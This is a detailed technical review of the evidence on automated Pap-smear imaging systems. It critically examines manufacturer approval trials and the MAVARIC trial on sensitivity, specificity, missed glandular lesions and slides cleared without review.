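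High agreement between repeated readings is limited evidence that the readings are correct. If the algorithm ranks a pale abnormal cell fortieth on a slide, it will probably rank it about fortieth on the next pass as well, and the reader will call the slide negative each time. These matching results raise kappa even though both are wrong. A laboratory is also least likely to notice errors that repeat.

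### Why glandular lesions are the hard case

The blank rates in the glandular row look alarming, but they come from only 10 slides. On the older imager, the 35.7% is 10 blank readings out of the 28 that Hologic could analyse. Each slide was read three times, so those 10 readings came from at least four slides. If exactly four of the 10 slides were troublesome, the 95% interval for the share of such slides would run from 12% to 74%. The difference between the two imagers, 10 of 28 against 12 of 27, is negligible. In Hologic's larger clinical study the order was reversed, and readers called glandular slides abnormal in 67.5% of readings on the newer imager against 53.8% on the older one.

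There are still good reasons to expect field selection to work worst for glandular lesions. A ranking that relies on nuclear darkness suits high-grade squamous cells, whose nuclei tend to be large, dark and separate from their neighbours. Glandular cells usually come off the cervix in sheets, strips and balls. Where they overlap, the camera records several nuclei as one dark patch, in healthy and diseased clusters alike. To distinguish healthy clusters from diseased ones, software has to separate the nuclei or judge the architecture of the group, such as how crowded it is and whether its edge is ragged. Cytyc's two extra fields for clusters address this, but two may be too few if a slide has a dozen healthy clusters.

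Small, pale cells are a different problem. Endometrial cancer starts in the lining of the womb, and its cells reach a Pap slide only when some drift down. They are often small and can look much like the normal cells of that lining. Some high-grade squamous lesions also have small cells with pale nuclei, which the ranking is likely to place low.

Sparse lesions are more likely to be left out of the selected fields, because only 22 are chosen and abnormal cells are ranked against everything else on the slide. Inflammation and degenerating cells produce many dark nuclei that can outrank them. A slide with 200 abnormal cells can have most of them outranked and still have some selected, but with only five, whether any are selected may depend on how many dark but harmless cells are in the sample.

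### Glandular cancers on imaged slides

In studies that started from confirmed disease, the imager located abnormal cells more often than the table suggests. Friedlander, Rudomina and Lin (2007), in *Effectiveness of the Thin Prep® Imaging System in the detection of adenocarcinoma*, collected 124 imaged Pap tests from women with histologically confirmed adenocarcinoma, which is cancer of glandular tissue. Two cytotechnologists independently reviewed the slides. They found atypical glandular cells on 70, and the imager had selected some of those cells on 68 (97%). With so few slides, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

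The laboratory had first reported nine of these slides as benign although they held atypical glandular cells. Six of the nine came from endometrial cancers. On eight of the nine, the cells were in the fields that the imager had selected, but the reader had failed to recognize them as atypical. This is some evidence that, with glandular disease, more misses come from the reader than from the imager's ranking of fields. But the reviewers were working on a collection of confirmed cancers, and people who know that a slide comes from a woman with cancer will find atypia in clusters they would have passed in routine screening. The true ratio of recognition misses to location misses is probably lower than eight to one.

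Akca and Erkilic (2022), in *Diagnostic utility of ThinPrep Imaging System® for detecting atypical glandular cells*, repeated the exercise on 126 slides from women with endometrial cancer, cervical adenocarcinoma or AIS. As in the earlier study, 70 slides had atypical glandular cells. Two experienced pathologists detected 66 of these with the imager but only 48 when they examined the slides manually. On the other four, none of the 22 fields selected by the imager contained an atypical cell. The gap in favour of the machine is striking, since a manual reader can look at the whole slide, and it fits the view that people fail at the searching stage. However, this study has the same hindsight problem, and 69% is a poor manual score for experts who were looking for glandular disease.

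Across the two studies, the algorithm selected at least one abnormal field on 134 of 140 slides (96%). Neither study reports how many abnormal fields the slides had, so it is unclear how much better this is than chance. If a slide had ten abnormal fields, random selection would include at least one of them 88% of the time.

A third study used a stricter test and got a lower figure. In *Accuracy of ThinPrep Imaging System in Detecting Atypical Glandular Cells* (2009), Jayamohan, Karabakhtsian and colleagues reviewed all 39 slides that their laboratory had screened with the imager over two years and reported as atypical glandular cells or adenocarcinoma. The selected fields contained the most diagnostically relevant cells on 32 slides (82%) but not on the other seven (18%), one of which was an adenocarcinoma.

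The 18% measures how often the laboratory needed more than the selected fields to reach the right diagnosis. It is not a miss rate, since all 39 women got an abnormal report in the end. Jayamohan and colleagues propose rescreening selected negatives and fully reviewing any slide that shows possibly atypical or reactive groups, or endometrial cells in a woman of 40 or over. These remedies all lower the threshold for looking beyond the 22 fields. If a lesion was outside the fields and nobody reviewed the slide further, the slide would have been reported as negative and could not have entered the study.

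Cytyc's main trial compared both methods on the same slides, but its panel found only 10 with atypical glandular cells. Four of these were negative in the imager arm and two in the manual arm, and none were negative in both. With so few slides, one method could be twice as good as the other without the difference showing up in the trial.

In the first two studies, about 44% of the women with confirmed cancer had no atypical glandular cells on the slide (54 of 124 in one and 56 of 126 in the other). This loss happens before the slide reaches a laboratory and is many times larger than any loss the choice of fields could cause. Many of these women had endometrial cancer, which a Pap test is not designed to find.

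Routine practice provides a cruder check. *Does the ThinPrep Imaging System increase the detection of high-risk HPV-positive ASC-US*, a 2009 study from Women and Infants Hospital in Providence, compared 108,371 tests from the 11 months before the laboratory adopted the imager with 104,555 from the 11 months after. Reports of atypical glandular cells fell from 158 (0.14%) to 126 (0.12%). Among the women who got such a report, the share with an abnormal biopsy rose from 20.9% to 31.0%, a difference the study reports as not statistically significant. The study nevertheless credits the imager with better detection, but its breakdown of the biopsies gives little support for that. Abnormal biopsies rose from 33 to 39, and low-grade squamous lesions account for the whole increase. Glandular cancers and AIS together went from 13 to 14.

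## Trials that read the same slides both ways

To test whether guided screening catches more disease than a person reading the whole slide, researchers must screen the same slides by both methods and decide which result was right for each slide. The makers of the ThinPrep Imaging System and the FocalPoint GS each ran such a trial to win approval in the United States. For the Integrated Imager, Hologic instead compared the new machine with the older ThinPrep Imaging System. In all three trials, pathologists determined the correct result by looking at the slides again.

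### The ThinPrep trial

Cytyc ran its trial at four American laboratories over eleven months. Biscotti, Dawson and colleagues published it in *Assisted primary screening using the automated ThinPrep Imaging System* (2005), and the current label, Hologic's *The ThinPrep Imaging System* (2021), has legible tables. Two cytotechnologists took part at each laboratory, eight in all, with 5 to 23 years of experience. They first screened the slides by hand, then screened the same slides with the imager 48 days later. Most of the women had come for routine screening, but 6% to 18%, depending on the site, had a recent abnormal result.

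Three outside cytopathologists then set the reference diagnosis, without knowing which laboratory a slide came from. If no two of them agreed, all three examined the slide together at a multi-headed microscope. The main analysis covers 9,550 slides. In the table, "manual" and "guided" refer to the final diagnosis from each method, including any pathologist's reading, and brackets show 95% intervals.

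| Panel's diagnosis | Abnormal slides | Guided sensitivity | Manual sensitivity | Difference in points | Range across the four sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US+ | 692 | 82.0% (78.8 to 84.8) | 75.6% (72.2 to 78.8) | +6.4 (2.6 to 10.0) | -2.8 to +14.4 |
| LSIL+ | 375 | 79.2% (74.7 to 83.2) | 79.7% (75.3 to 83.7) | -0.5 (-5.0 to 4.0) | -6.3 to +8.1 |
| HSIL+ | 139 | 79.9% (72.2 to 86.2) | 74.1% (66.0 to 81.2) | +5.8 (-1.1 to 12.6) | -2.5 to +13.6 |

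Only the gain in sensitivity for ASC-US+, meaning any abnormality, is statistically significant. Specificity hardly changed. At the ASC-US+ threshold it was 97.6% with manual screening and 97.8% with the imager. At HSIL+ it rose from 99.4% to 99.6%, a statistically significant difference that reduced false positives from 53 to 33.

The 6.4 points come to 44 slides. Most of them are slides that the panel called ASC-US, as a count of the abnormal slides that each method reported as negative makes clear:

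| Panel's diagnosis | Slides examined by the panel | Negative by hand | Negative with the imager |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US | 251 | 83 | 45 |
| Atypical glandular cells | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| LSIL | 236 | 21 | 17 |
| HSIL | 138 | 6 | 2 |
| Cancer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 636 | 112 | 68 |

ASC-US, the doubtful category, accounts for 38 of the net gain of 44 slides. LSIL and HSIL each gained four.

The gain also came mostly from one laboratory.

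| Site | Manual sensitivity, ASC-US+ | Guided sensitivity, ASC-US+ | Net slides gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 78.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 77.5% | 33 |
| 3 | 80.6% | 94.2% | 14 |
| 4 | 87.2% | 84.4% | -5 |

Manual sensitivity differed by 24 points between the best and the worst laboratory, nearly four times the average difference between the two methods. The laboratories with the lowest manual sensitivity gained the most and the best lost a little, as the break-even formula predicts. Site 3 is a partial exception, because it had the second-best manual result and still gained 13.6 points.

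### Missing a lesion and undergrading it

A sensitivity of 79.9% for HSIL+ sounds as if guided screening lost one high-grade lesion in five. In fact the trial counted a slide as missed whenever the laboratory reported anything milder than HSIL. The reports on the 138 slides that the panel called HSIL were:

| Laboratory's report | By hand | With the imager |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 6 | 2 |
| ASC-US or atypical glandular cells | 9 | 9 |
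| LSIL | 21 | 17 |
| HSIL or cancer | 102 | 110 |

With the imager, two of the 138 slides (1.4%) were reported as negative. The other 26 misses were noticed but graded too low. Grading is the last step, after the reader has triggered full review, so the choice of fields has little effect on it. Undergrading still matters, because a woman reported as LSIL may wait longer for a biopsy than one reported as HSIL, but she does get follow-up.

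For the narrower view, two against six is the more relevant comparison, and it favours the imager, but the numbers are very small. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven among eight slides would occur about three times in ten. The 95% interval around the 1.4% reaches up to 5.1%.

The totals don't show how often the two readings disagreed. The guided readings caught 109 abnormal slides that the manual readings had missed, but missed 65 that the manual readings had caught. Of those 65, which the panel judged abnormal, 42 were ASC-US, 17 LSIL, four glandular and two HSIL. Cytyc does not report how many were location misses and how many were recognition misses, though that split would be more useful for judging the algorithm than any of the trial's headline percentages.

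### Slides that both methods called negative

The results so far depend on at least one of the two readings having found an abnormality. The panel examined all 639 slides on which the methods disagreed and all 355 that both methods placed in the same abnormal category. It also examined a random 428 (5%) of the remaining 8,550 slides, which were negative by both methods.

Three of the 428 sampled slides were ASC-US. If the sample is typical, the full 8,550 contained about 60 abnormal slides that both methods had missed (3 ÷ 428 × 8,550). Cytyc allowed for this with multiple imputation, which estimates results for the unexamined slides from those of the examined ones. The sensitivity table therefore counts 692 abnormal slides, although the panel identified 636.

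The estimate of 60 shared misses is imprecise because it rests on three slides, and its 95% interval runs from about 12 to about 174. With 12 shared misses, sensitivity for ASC-US+ would be 88% for guided screening and 81% for manual screening. With 174, the figures would be 70% and 65%. The difference between the methods is five to seven points in either case, so the comparison holds, but the sensitivities themselves are too uncertain to report to a decimal place. The published interval for guided sensitivity, 78.8% to 84.8%, matches a simple calculation that assumes exactly 692 abnormal slides, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about that number.

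The estimate can also be compared with the number of abnormal slides both methods would miss if their errors were independent. Manual readers caught 459 of the 568 abnormal slides that guided readers caught, or 81%. If the 65 they caught among the slides that guided readers missed were also 81% of the abnormal ones, only about 15 would have escaped both. The estimate from the sample is four times as high. A difference in this direction is expected when the same slides are hard for everyone, but the interval starts at 12, so it doesn't exclude 15.

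All three missed slides were ASC-US, so the HSIL+ figures include no imputed slides. But finding no HSIL+ in 428 slides is compatible with up to about 60 in 8,550. There is no reason to think the real number was anywhere near that, since each method alone missed so few of the known HSIL slides. Even ten HSIL slides missed by both methods, though, would lower guided sensitivity from 79.9% to 74.5% and manual sensitivity from 74.1% to 69.1%.

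### What the narrower view left out

Besides precancer, cytotechnologists report infections, inflammation and other benign changes. They recorded benign changes on 293 of the 9,550 slides (3.1%) in the guided readings and on 405 (4.2%) when reading by hand. With guidance, reports of inflammation fell from 218 to 156, of changes from thinning tissue after menopause from 68 to 46, and of the yeast *Candida* from 47 to 31. Reports of *Trichomonas*, a sexually transmitted parasite, stayed at eight.

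The panel did not check these findings, so some of the extra manual reports may have been wrong. Still, a fall of more than a quarter is what one would expect from an imager that ranks cells by their nuclei, because a strand of yeast has no dark nucleus. In Hologic's later comparison of two imagers that both show 22 fields, the counts were nearly equal (402 and 420), which also suggests that the fall came from looking at less of the slide.

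Something similar happened with endocervical cells, which come from the canal of the cervix and show that the clinician sampled the area where most cancers start. Among slides with enough cells to report, manual readers noted that these cells were absent on 1,196 and guided readers on 1,397. Many of the extra 201 slides presumably did contain the cells, in fields the guided readers did not view.

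The more serious loss was in recognising unsatisfactory slides, which have too few readable cells to support a result. The panel judged 58 slides unsatisfactory. Manual readers had recognised 17 of them (29.3%) and guided readers eight (13.8%), a difference of 15.5 points with an interval from 5.0 to 25.9. The slides they missed were reported with a result. A woman whose unsatisfactory slide is reported as negative believes she has been screened when she barely has, and nobody invites her back for a repeat.

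Neither method was good for recognising unsatisfactory slides, and the laboratories clearly worked to different standards. At site 1, readers recognised none of the 21 unsatisfactory slides with either method. At site 2, manual readers recognised all six and guided readers recognised one. Manual readers also rejected 49 slides that the panel considered adequate, compared with 21 for guided readers, so they detected more unsatisfactory slides partly because they rejected slides more readily.

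Cytyc then studied the slides on which the two methods disagreed. It compared several ways of judging adequacy with a controlled cell count, and found that the estimation methods then in use did not agree with the count or with one another. The company therefore told laboratories to count cells instead. The change may have worked, since readers using the same older imager in Hologic's later trial recognised 78.9% of unsatisfactory slides, though that trial used a different and specially chosen set.

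The imager could not read 732 of the trial's 10,359 slides (7.1%). Hologic lists the causes as air bubbles, focus problems, slides that were too dense, unreadable identification numbers, slides out of position, two slides in one slot, and slides that had already been processed. Excluding these slides leaves 9,627, the same number as in the adequacy analysis, so the trial's results appear to describe only the slides that the imager could read.

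For most purposes, the slides that the imager cannot read make little difference. A laboratory that screens 7.1% of its slides by hand at 75.6% sensitivity and the rest with the imager at 82.0% has an overall sensitivity of 81.5%. This calculation assumes that unreadable slides are no harder for people to screen than other slides, which is doubtful for the dense ones. Unreadable slides have probably become less common since. In a later timing study of the Integrated Imager, cytotechnologists fully reviewed 35 of 1,898 slides (1.8%) by hand without looking at selected fields, presumably because the imaging had failed.

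### The FocalPoint GS trial

BD's system appeared to do better in its trial. In *The Becton Dickinson FocalPoint GS Imaging System*, Wilbur, Black-Schaffer and colleagues (2009) report on 12,313 SurePath slides, each screened both by routine manual review and by computer-assisted review of selected fields. The trial was prospective and masked, so readers in one arm did not know the results of the other. Each slide's reference diagnosis again came from adjudication.

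Sensitivity in the computer-assisted arm was 19.6% higher for HSIL+ and 9.8% higher for LSIL+ (both P < 0.0001). Specificity was slightly but significantly lower at both thresholds. For ASC-US+, neither measure differed significantly between the arms. Whether the 19.6% is in percentage points or relative to manual sensitivity, it is far more than the ThinPrep imager's gain for HSIL+ of 5.8 points, or 7.8% of manual sensitivity.

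Cytyc's imager improved results on doubtful slides but showed no significant gain on serious ones, while BD's improved results on serious slides but not overall. BD's result is more attractive for a screening programme because HSIL most needs finding, and Wilbur and colleagues suggest that the system improves accuracy for important lesions without adding equivocal reports. A large gain on serious slides could easily disappear in an overall average dominated by ASC-US. In Cytyc's trial, for example, HSIL+ made up only 139 of the 692 abnormal slides.

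BD's arms differed in quality control as well as in screening method. The manual arm had the usual quality-control rescreening, while the computer-assisted arm had BD's directed quality control. A second cytotechnologist reading whole slides may therefore have found some of the lesions credited to the computer-assisted arm.

A hypothetical example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose that first readers miss 30 of 100 HSIL slides in each arm, so the selected fields bring no benefit. In the manual arm, rescreening a random 10% of negatives sends about three of the missed slides to a second reader. In the assisted arm, rescreening the highest-scoring 15% of negatives sends 15, if half of the missed slides score that high. If the second readers catch every HSIL slide they are given, the assisted arm finds 85 of the 100 slides and the manual arm finds 73, a 12-point difference that comes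 entirely from rescreening.

The trial can't separate the effects of the two features, so the 19.6% should not be quoted as the effect of location guidance. This doesn't matter to a laboratory deciding whether to buy the FocalPoint GS, because it would get both, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what happens when a reader sees ten fields instead of the whole slide.

### The Integrated Imager against its predecessor

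The third approval trial had no manual arm. Hologic's *The ThinPrep Integrated Imager* compares the single-desk machine with the older imager on 2,520 slides from 1,260 specimens. A panel had settled the diagnoses in a previous study. Each of three laboratories received 840 slides, and three pairs of a cytotechnologist and a pathologist read them all, first on the new imager and two weeks later on the old one. Six slides were broken, which left 7,542 readings on each machine.

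| Threshold | Sensitivity, older imager | Sensitivity, Integrated Imager | Specificity, older imager | Specificity, Integrated Imager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US+ | 86.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| LSIL+ | 77.8% | 83.7% | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| ASC-H+ | 73.3% | 80.7% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| HSIL+ | 59.6% | 67.5% | 95.1% | 94.0% |

Hologic concludes that the two machines are similar, but the new one has higher sensitivity and lower specificity at all four thresholds, and none of the intervals for the differences includes zero. A better algorithm could explain these differences, but so could readers who had become quicker to call a cell abnormal. Everyone used the new imager first, so the same pattern would appear if readers were wary at the start of the study and had relaxed by the second round.

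Most of the gain for HSIL+ again comes from grading. Readers called HSIL slides negative in 13 of 570 readings on the older imager (2.3%) and in four of 570 on the new one (0.7%). They called no cancer slide negative on either. On slides the panel had called negative, the share of readings without a false alarm fell from 90.0% to 88.1%. At these rates, readers screening 10,000 women, of whom 100 have HSIL on the slide and the rest have no abnormality, would find one or two more HSIL slides with the new imager and raise about 190 more false alarms. In practice there would probably be fewer extra false alarms for each extra HSIL slide found, because readers raise fewer alarms than they do in a study where half the slides are abnormal.

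Hologic's confidence intervals are also too narrow. The older imager's 59.6% has an interval of 55.9% to 63.3%, which would be correct for 684 independent readings. But the readings came from 228 slides, each read three times, and most women contributed two slides. If the three readings of each slide always agreed, the interval would be nearly twice as wide.

This trial also shows the risk of comparing results across trials. The same older imager had a sensitivity for HSIL+ of 79.9% in Cytyc's trial and 59.6% in this one. Its specificity at the ASC-US+ threshold was 97.8% in Cytyc's trial and 89.8% here, so its false-positive rate was nearly five times as high. The slides, readers and panels differed between the trials, and these differences evidently affected the results more than any difference between the methods being tested.

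### Two later comparisons with manual reading

Cytyc's one significant gain in sensitivity did not reappear when Hologic repeated the comparison on a newer slide processor. That study, reported in the same label, used 1,260 slides from specimens of known diagnosis. For ASC-US+, guided readers agreed with the panel on 92.3% of abnormal readings and manual readers on 92.7%. The interval for the difference runs from -1.9 to 1.1 points, which excludes a gain close to the earlier 6.4. For LSIL+, where the first trial had found no significant difference, guided readers were slightly ahead, at 90.6% against 88.3%.

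Manual readers caught 75.6% of abnormal slides in the first trial, which left the imager much more room to improve on manual reading than in the second. Readers who know that a study contains many abnormal slides tend to look harder, which leaves an imager little to add. It is hard to say which study better reflects an ordinary working day, but the first at least used an ordinary mix of slides.

Hologic's Genius system went through the same kind of trial before it was authorised in January 2024. It shows readers an image of the whole cell spot beside the selected objects (Innolitics, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm*, 2024). According to the FDA, three teams at each of four laboratories read a total of 1,994 slides by hand, then with the older imager, then with Genius. Sensitivity for HSIL+ was 74.0% by hand and 81.5% with Genius. With each method,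 readers called HSIL slides negative in 23 of 762 readings, so almost all of the improvement was in how they graded the slides they called abnormal.

The direction of the effect again varied by laboratory. With Genius, sensitivity for HSIL+ fell by 10.0 percentage points in the laboratory with the highest manual sensitivity (87.4%) and rose by 29.4 points in the one with the lowest (54.4%). The two trials, more than twenty years apart and using different generations of software, suggest that the benefit of machine assistance depends heavily on how well a laboratory performs without it.

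### Order, readers and sponsors

Cytyc's laboratories always read by hand first and with the imager second. Readers are unlikely to remember one slide among some 2,500 after 48 days, but the fixed order is still a weakness because anything that changed between the readings, such as practice, staffing or a drift towards calling more ASC-US, counts as an effect of the imager. Reading half the slides in the opposite order would have removed the problem with little extra effort. Practice alone does not explain all the results well, since the Integrated Imager was used first in its trial and still had the higher sensitivity.

 

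Cytyc's intervals treat the slides as the sample and the eight cytotechnologists as fixed. They therefore apply to these eight people reading more slides, but a laboratory director wants to know how other people would perform. A rough estimate comes from treating the four laboratories as the sample. Their differences for ASC-US+ were +1.1, +14.4, +13.6 and -2.8 points, with a mean of 6.6 and a 95% interval from about -7 to +20. By this estimate, the trial doesn't establish whether the next laboratory to install the imager would gain or lose.

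The manufacturers paid for the trials of their own products, trained the readers and chose the laboratories, all of which had long experience with the type of slide used. Regulators examined the data, which limits what a company can leave out, but their review could not change choices made at the start, such as BD's decision to pair its selected fields with its own form of quality control.

### A reference standard made of more readings

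The panel's diagnosis is another reading of the same slide. If the clinician's brush missed the lesion, the slide holds no abnormal cells and the panel calls it negative. A negative result from either method then counts as correct, even though the woman has precancer. Hologic acknowledges in its account of the 1,260-slide study that clinical sensitivity and specificity "cannot be measured" from cytology alone. It instead reports "percent agreement", which is calculated the same way.

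Panels also make mistakes about cells that are on the slide. Of the 994 slides read as abnormal by at least one method in Cytyc's trial, the panel judged 361 (36%) to be negative, including 54 read as abnormal by both methods. Many of these were surely borderline slides, on which the panel's view is as good as any. But pathologists on a panel tend to make the same mistakes as other pathologists, so a lesion that experts commonly mistake for a harmless change would be counted as truly negative.

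Eight slides were called abnormal in the manual reading, two as cancer and six as HSIL, but negative in the guided reading. The panel also called them negative, so the trial counted them as eight false positives for manual reading and eight correct results for the imager. They account for a good part of the imager's 20-slide advantage in specificity for HSIL+. The panel may well have been right about all eight, but only biopsies could confirm that. The British MAVARIC trial later used tissue as its reference standard.

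## Trials that checked the result against tissue

*MAVARIC* (Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology; Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports on 72,837 slides that one large Manchester laboratory received between March 2006 and February 2009. About 95% came from women aged 25 to 64, the ages at which England invites them for screening. Public research money from the British health service funded the trial, and neither BD nor Hologic helped run it or analyse the results.

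### How the Manchester trial worked

The trial team first randomised general practices to send either ThinPrep or SurePath samples, because a practice could not easily use both, and then randomised each slide to one of two arms. In the manual-only arm (24,566 slides), a cytotechnologist read the whole slide manually. In the paired arm (48,271 slides), a cytotechnologist first did a guided reading on the ThinPrep Imaging System or the FocalPoint GS, depending on the sample type, and then someone, usually a colleague, read the whole slide manually.

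Every slide in the paired arm had both a guided and a manual reading. The manual-only arm was included mainly so that manual readers, who received slides from both arms mixed together, could not tell whether a slide had already been read. Knowing this might have made them relax or try harder. The team removed the marker pens from the Review Scopes so that guided readers left no ink, kept the guided results on separate sheets and put the slides back in numerical order. It also stained every ThinPrep slide in the laboratory with Hologic's darker stain. The masking seems to have worked, since manual readers called 5.48% of adequate routine slides abnormal in the paired arm and 5.52% in the manual-only arm.

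In both arms, slides that the first reader called negative or inadequate went to a second person for rapid review, a look at the whole slide in about 90 seconds. This was standard British practice, but most negative slides in American laboratories don't get a second review. In the guided arm, rapid review could catch some location misses.

The worse of the two readings determined the woman's follow-up. British laboratories graded abnormal cells as borderline, or as mild, moderate or severe dyskaryosis, which correspond roughly to ASC-US, LSIL and HSIL. Women with moderate or severe changes went straight to colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification and can take a biopsy. Most women with borderline or mild changes were first tested for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and went to colposcopy only if the test was positive.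 The pathologists who read the biopsies knew the grade of the smear but not how the laboratory had read it.

Kitchener and colleagues based the sample size on the number of lesions. With about 630 cases of CIN2+ in the paired arm, the trial would have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of five percentage points in sensitivity if the two methods were equally sensitive. Recruitment was slow, so the team reduced the planned total from 100,000 slides to 75,000 by shrinking only the manual-only arm, which produced the one-to-two split. The paired arm had 707 cases.

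### What guided reading missed

Doctors take biopsies only from women whom some test has flagged, so nobody knows how many lesions both readings missed. The trial therefore can't measure the absolute sensitivity of either method, but it can measure the ratio of the two sensitivities, because the unknown total number of lesions cancels out. The table groups the biopsy-proven lesions in the paired arm by which reading would have sent the woman to colposcopy.

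| Biopsy result | Both readings | Manual only | Guided only | Neither | Relative sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN2+ | 577 | 83 | 31 | 16 | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.95) |
| CIN3+ | 340 | 39 | 21 | 4 | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) |

Guided reading found 608 cases of CIN2+, 8% fewer than the 660 that manual reading found. That is about one extra missed case for every 930 women screened. If manual reading finds 79% of all CIN2+, the figure that Kitchener and colleagues took from earlier research, guided reading's sensitivity is 6.3 percentage points lower.

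The trial established that guided reading was worse, but not that it was worse by more than the team's margin for non-equivalence. The team had set that margin at five percentage points, which it equated to a relative loss of about 6.5%. The interval for the relative loss runs from 5% to 11%.

CIN2 accounted for 34 of the net loss of 52 lesions. It is the mildest grade that doctors usually treat, and it often goes away without treatment. The loss for CIN3+, which covers severe precancer and cancer, was smaller (5%), and its confidence interval only just excludes no difference. Each method caught one squamous cancer that the other missed.

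Guided reading was slightly more specific than manual reading, at 97.3% against 96.8%, a relative gain of 0.6% (interval 0.5% to 0.7%). Manual readers found more lesions but also sent more healthy women to colposcopy. Kitchener and colleagues estimated that manual reading needed 250 more colposcopies to find 47 more cases of CIN2+, or about one case in five examinations. The English programme already accepted that yield for women with low-grade smears and a positive HPV test.

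The difference between manual and guided reading arose mostly at the first reading, among mild abnormalities. At that reading, manual screeners called 7.5% of slides borderline or mildly abnormal, compared with 5.3% for guided screeners. Guided screeners called more slides moderately abnormal or worse, 630 compared with 572. Of the 83 lesions that only manual reading caught, 54 came from slides reported as borderline or mild after all the checking.

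The HPV test doesn't depend on a reader's judgment, so it helps check whether manual readers were simply quicker to call slides abnormal. In Manchester, about 15% of women with normal smears would be expected to carry the virus. Of the slides that ended up negative on guided reading but had an HPV test, nearly always because manual reading had flagged them, 325 of 731 (44%) were positive. Many of these women therefore had something to find. In the other direction, 133 of 289 slides that manual reading passed were also positive, but there were far fewer such slides.

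Guided readers also called fewer slides inadequate than manual readers did (1.8% against 2.8%), as in Cytyc's trial. They called 556 slides negative that manual readers had judged inadequate, and the reverse happened with 69 slides. Kitchener and colleagues left these slides out of the sensitivity analysis.

### Whether the missed cells were in the fields

MAVARIC is unusual in including a second review of slides. When the two readings of a slide disagreed and the woman had CIN2+, two cytopathologists and the laboratory's trial coordinator re-examined the selected fields without knowing either result. They decided by majority, counting an interpretation error (a recognition miss) if they saw abnormal cells in the fields and a location error if they agreed that the fields looked normal.

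They could review 61 of the 83 lesions that only manual reading had caught:

| What the review found | Slides |
|---|---|
| Abnormal cells were in the selected fields | 46 |
| No abnormal cells in the fields | 9 |
| FocalPoint had marked the slide "No Further Review", so no one had examined its fields | 6 |

Kitchener and colleagues count the last two rows together as 15 location errors. The six "No Further Review" slides are a different kind of failure, because the machine cleared the whole slide and no guided reader examined it. Excluding these six, the abnormal cells were in view on 46 of 55 slides, or 84%.

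This evidence does not cover the remaining 22 slides. The reviewers could not open the fields of 16, mostly because someone had already signed the slides out on the machine, and six were still outstanding. Fifteen of the 16 were SurePath slides. Even if all 22 were location errors, recognition misses would still make up 46 of 83, a narrow majority.

Hindsight bias is a bigger concern. To hide which slides were discordant, the team mixed in ten slides that both methods had called abnormal, but those women also had CIN2+. Because the whole review set came from women with disease, as in the studies of glandular cancers, the true share of recognition misses is probably somewhat lower than 84%.

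With that caution, the review gives rough values for the formula used earlier. If the unreviewed slides divided like the others, about 12 of the 691 lesions that at least one method caught were location misses, which puts L at about 98%. About 63 were recognition misses, so readers recognised about 91% of the slides on which the algorithm had located abnormal cells. Manual reading caught 95.5% of the 691. By the break-even rule, a guided reader would have had to recognise about 97% of located slides to match that. A perfect algorithm would have recovered only a small part of the lost sensitivity. All these percentages are too high because the 691 exclude lesions that both methods missed.

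The panel then looked at 39 of the recognition misses to find out why the readers had passed them. Nine had few cells in the fields. On seven, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field, where a reader who looks only at the centre can overlook them. A manual screener overlaps neighbouring fields, so a cell at the edge of one view comes nearer the middle of the next, but the imager's fields do not overlap. Six slides had dark, crowded clumps, three had inflammation, and one each had pale cells, small cells and blood. Two were hard to grade. On nine slides, all of them ThinPrep, the panel found no reason. The panel also thought that readers judged difficult cells less well when they could not compare them with the rest of the slide.

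### The two systems compared

For the comparison between the FocalPoint GS and the ThinPrep imager, Kitchener and colleagues used only routine samples from women aged 25 to 64.

| | FocalPoint GS | ThinPrep Imaging System |
|---|---|---|
| Relative sensitivity, CIN2+ | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.96) | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) |
| Relative sensitivity, CIN3+ | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.99) | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.03) |
| CIN2+ caught by manual reading only | 31 | 28 |
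| CIN2+ caught by guided reading only | 11 | 11 |
| CIN3+ caught by manual reading only | 18 | 10 |
| CIN3+ caught by guided reading only | 7 | 6 |

Both systems detected less CIN2+ than manual reading of the same slides, and the difference between the two systems is well within chance. The team had not designed the trial to detect a difference between them. The FocalPoint figures include slides that the machine cleared without a first reading, while a person looked at the 22 fields of every ThinPrep slide the imager could process. The trial therefore compares whole systems and can't show whether 10 fields are worse than 22.

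### "No Further Review" in practice

The FocalPoint's option to clear slides unread did better than the guided reading. In Manchester, slides that the machine marked "No Further Review" skipped the first reading and went straight to rapid review. They do not skip the first reading in BD's current workflow for the GS station. Each cleared slide in the trial also had a full manual reading, so the team could check what the option would have missed. The team could retrieve the machine's ranking for 20,882 slides.

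| FocalPoint's group | Slides | CIN2+ | CIN3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Further Review | 4,569 | 10 | 4 |
| Quintile 5 (least suspicious) | 3,474 | 18 | 10 |
| Quintile 4 | 3,303 | 18 | 10 |
| Quintile 3 | 3,270 | 29 | 16 |
| Quintile 2 | 3,238 | 41 | 28 |
| Quintile 1 (most suspicious) | 3,028 | 205 | 116 |
| All | 20,882 | 321 | 184 |

FocalPoint cleared 21.9% of the slides, and those slides accounted for 10 of the 321 CIN2+ lesions (3.1%). Clearing the same number of slides at random would have missed about 70 lesions. The most suspicious fifth of the remaining slides accounted for 64% of the CIN2+.

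Eight of the ten came from women who were not having routine screening, such as those in follow-up after an earlier abnormality. Among routine samples, the 3,740 slides the machine cleared included two of the 222 CIN2+ cases (0.9%, with a confidence interval reaching about 3%). The result supports BD's rule against using the Profiler on slides that a laboratory has designated as high-risk, because the score is less reliable for those women.

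Rapid review added little. It flagged 26 of the cleared slides as something other than negative but missed all four with CIN3+. The count of ten is a minimum, because a woman whose cleared slide also looked normal to the manual reader usually had no colposcopy.

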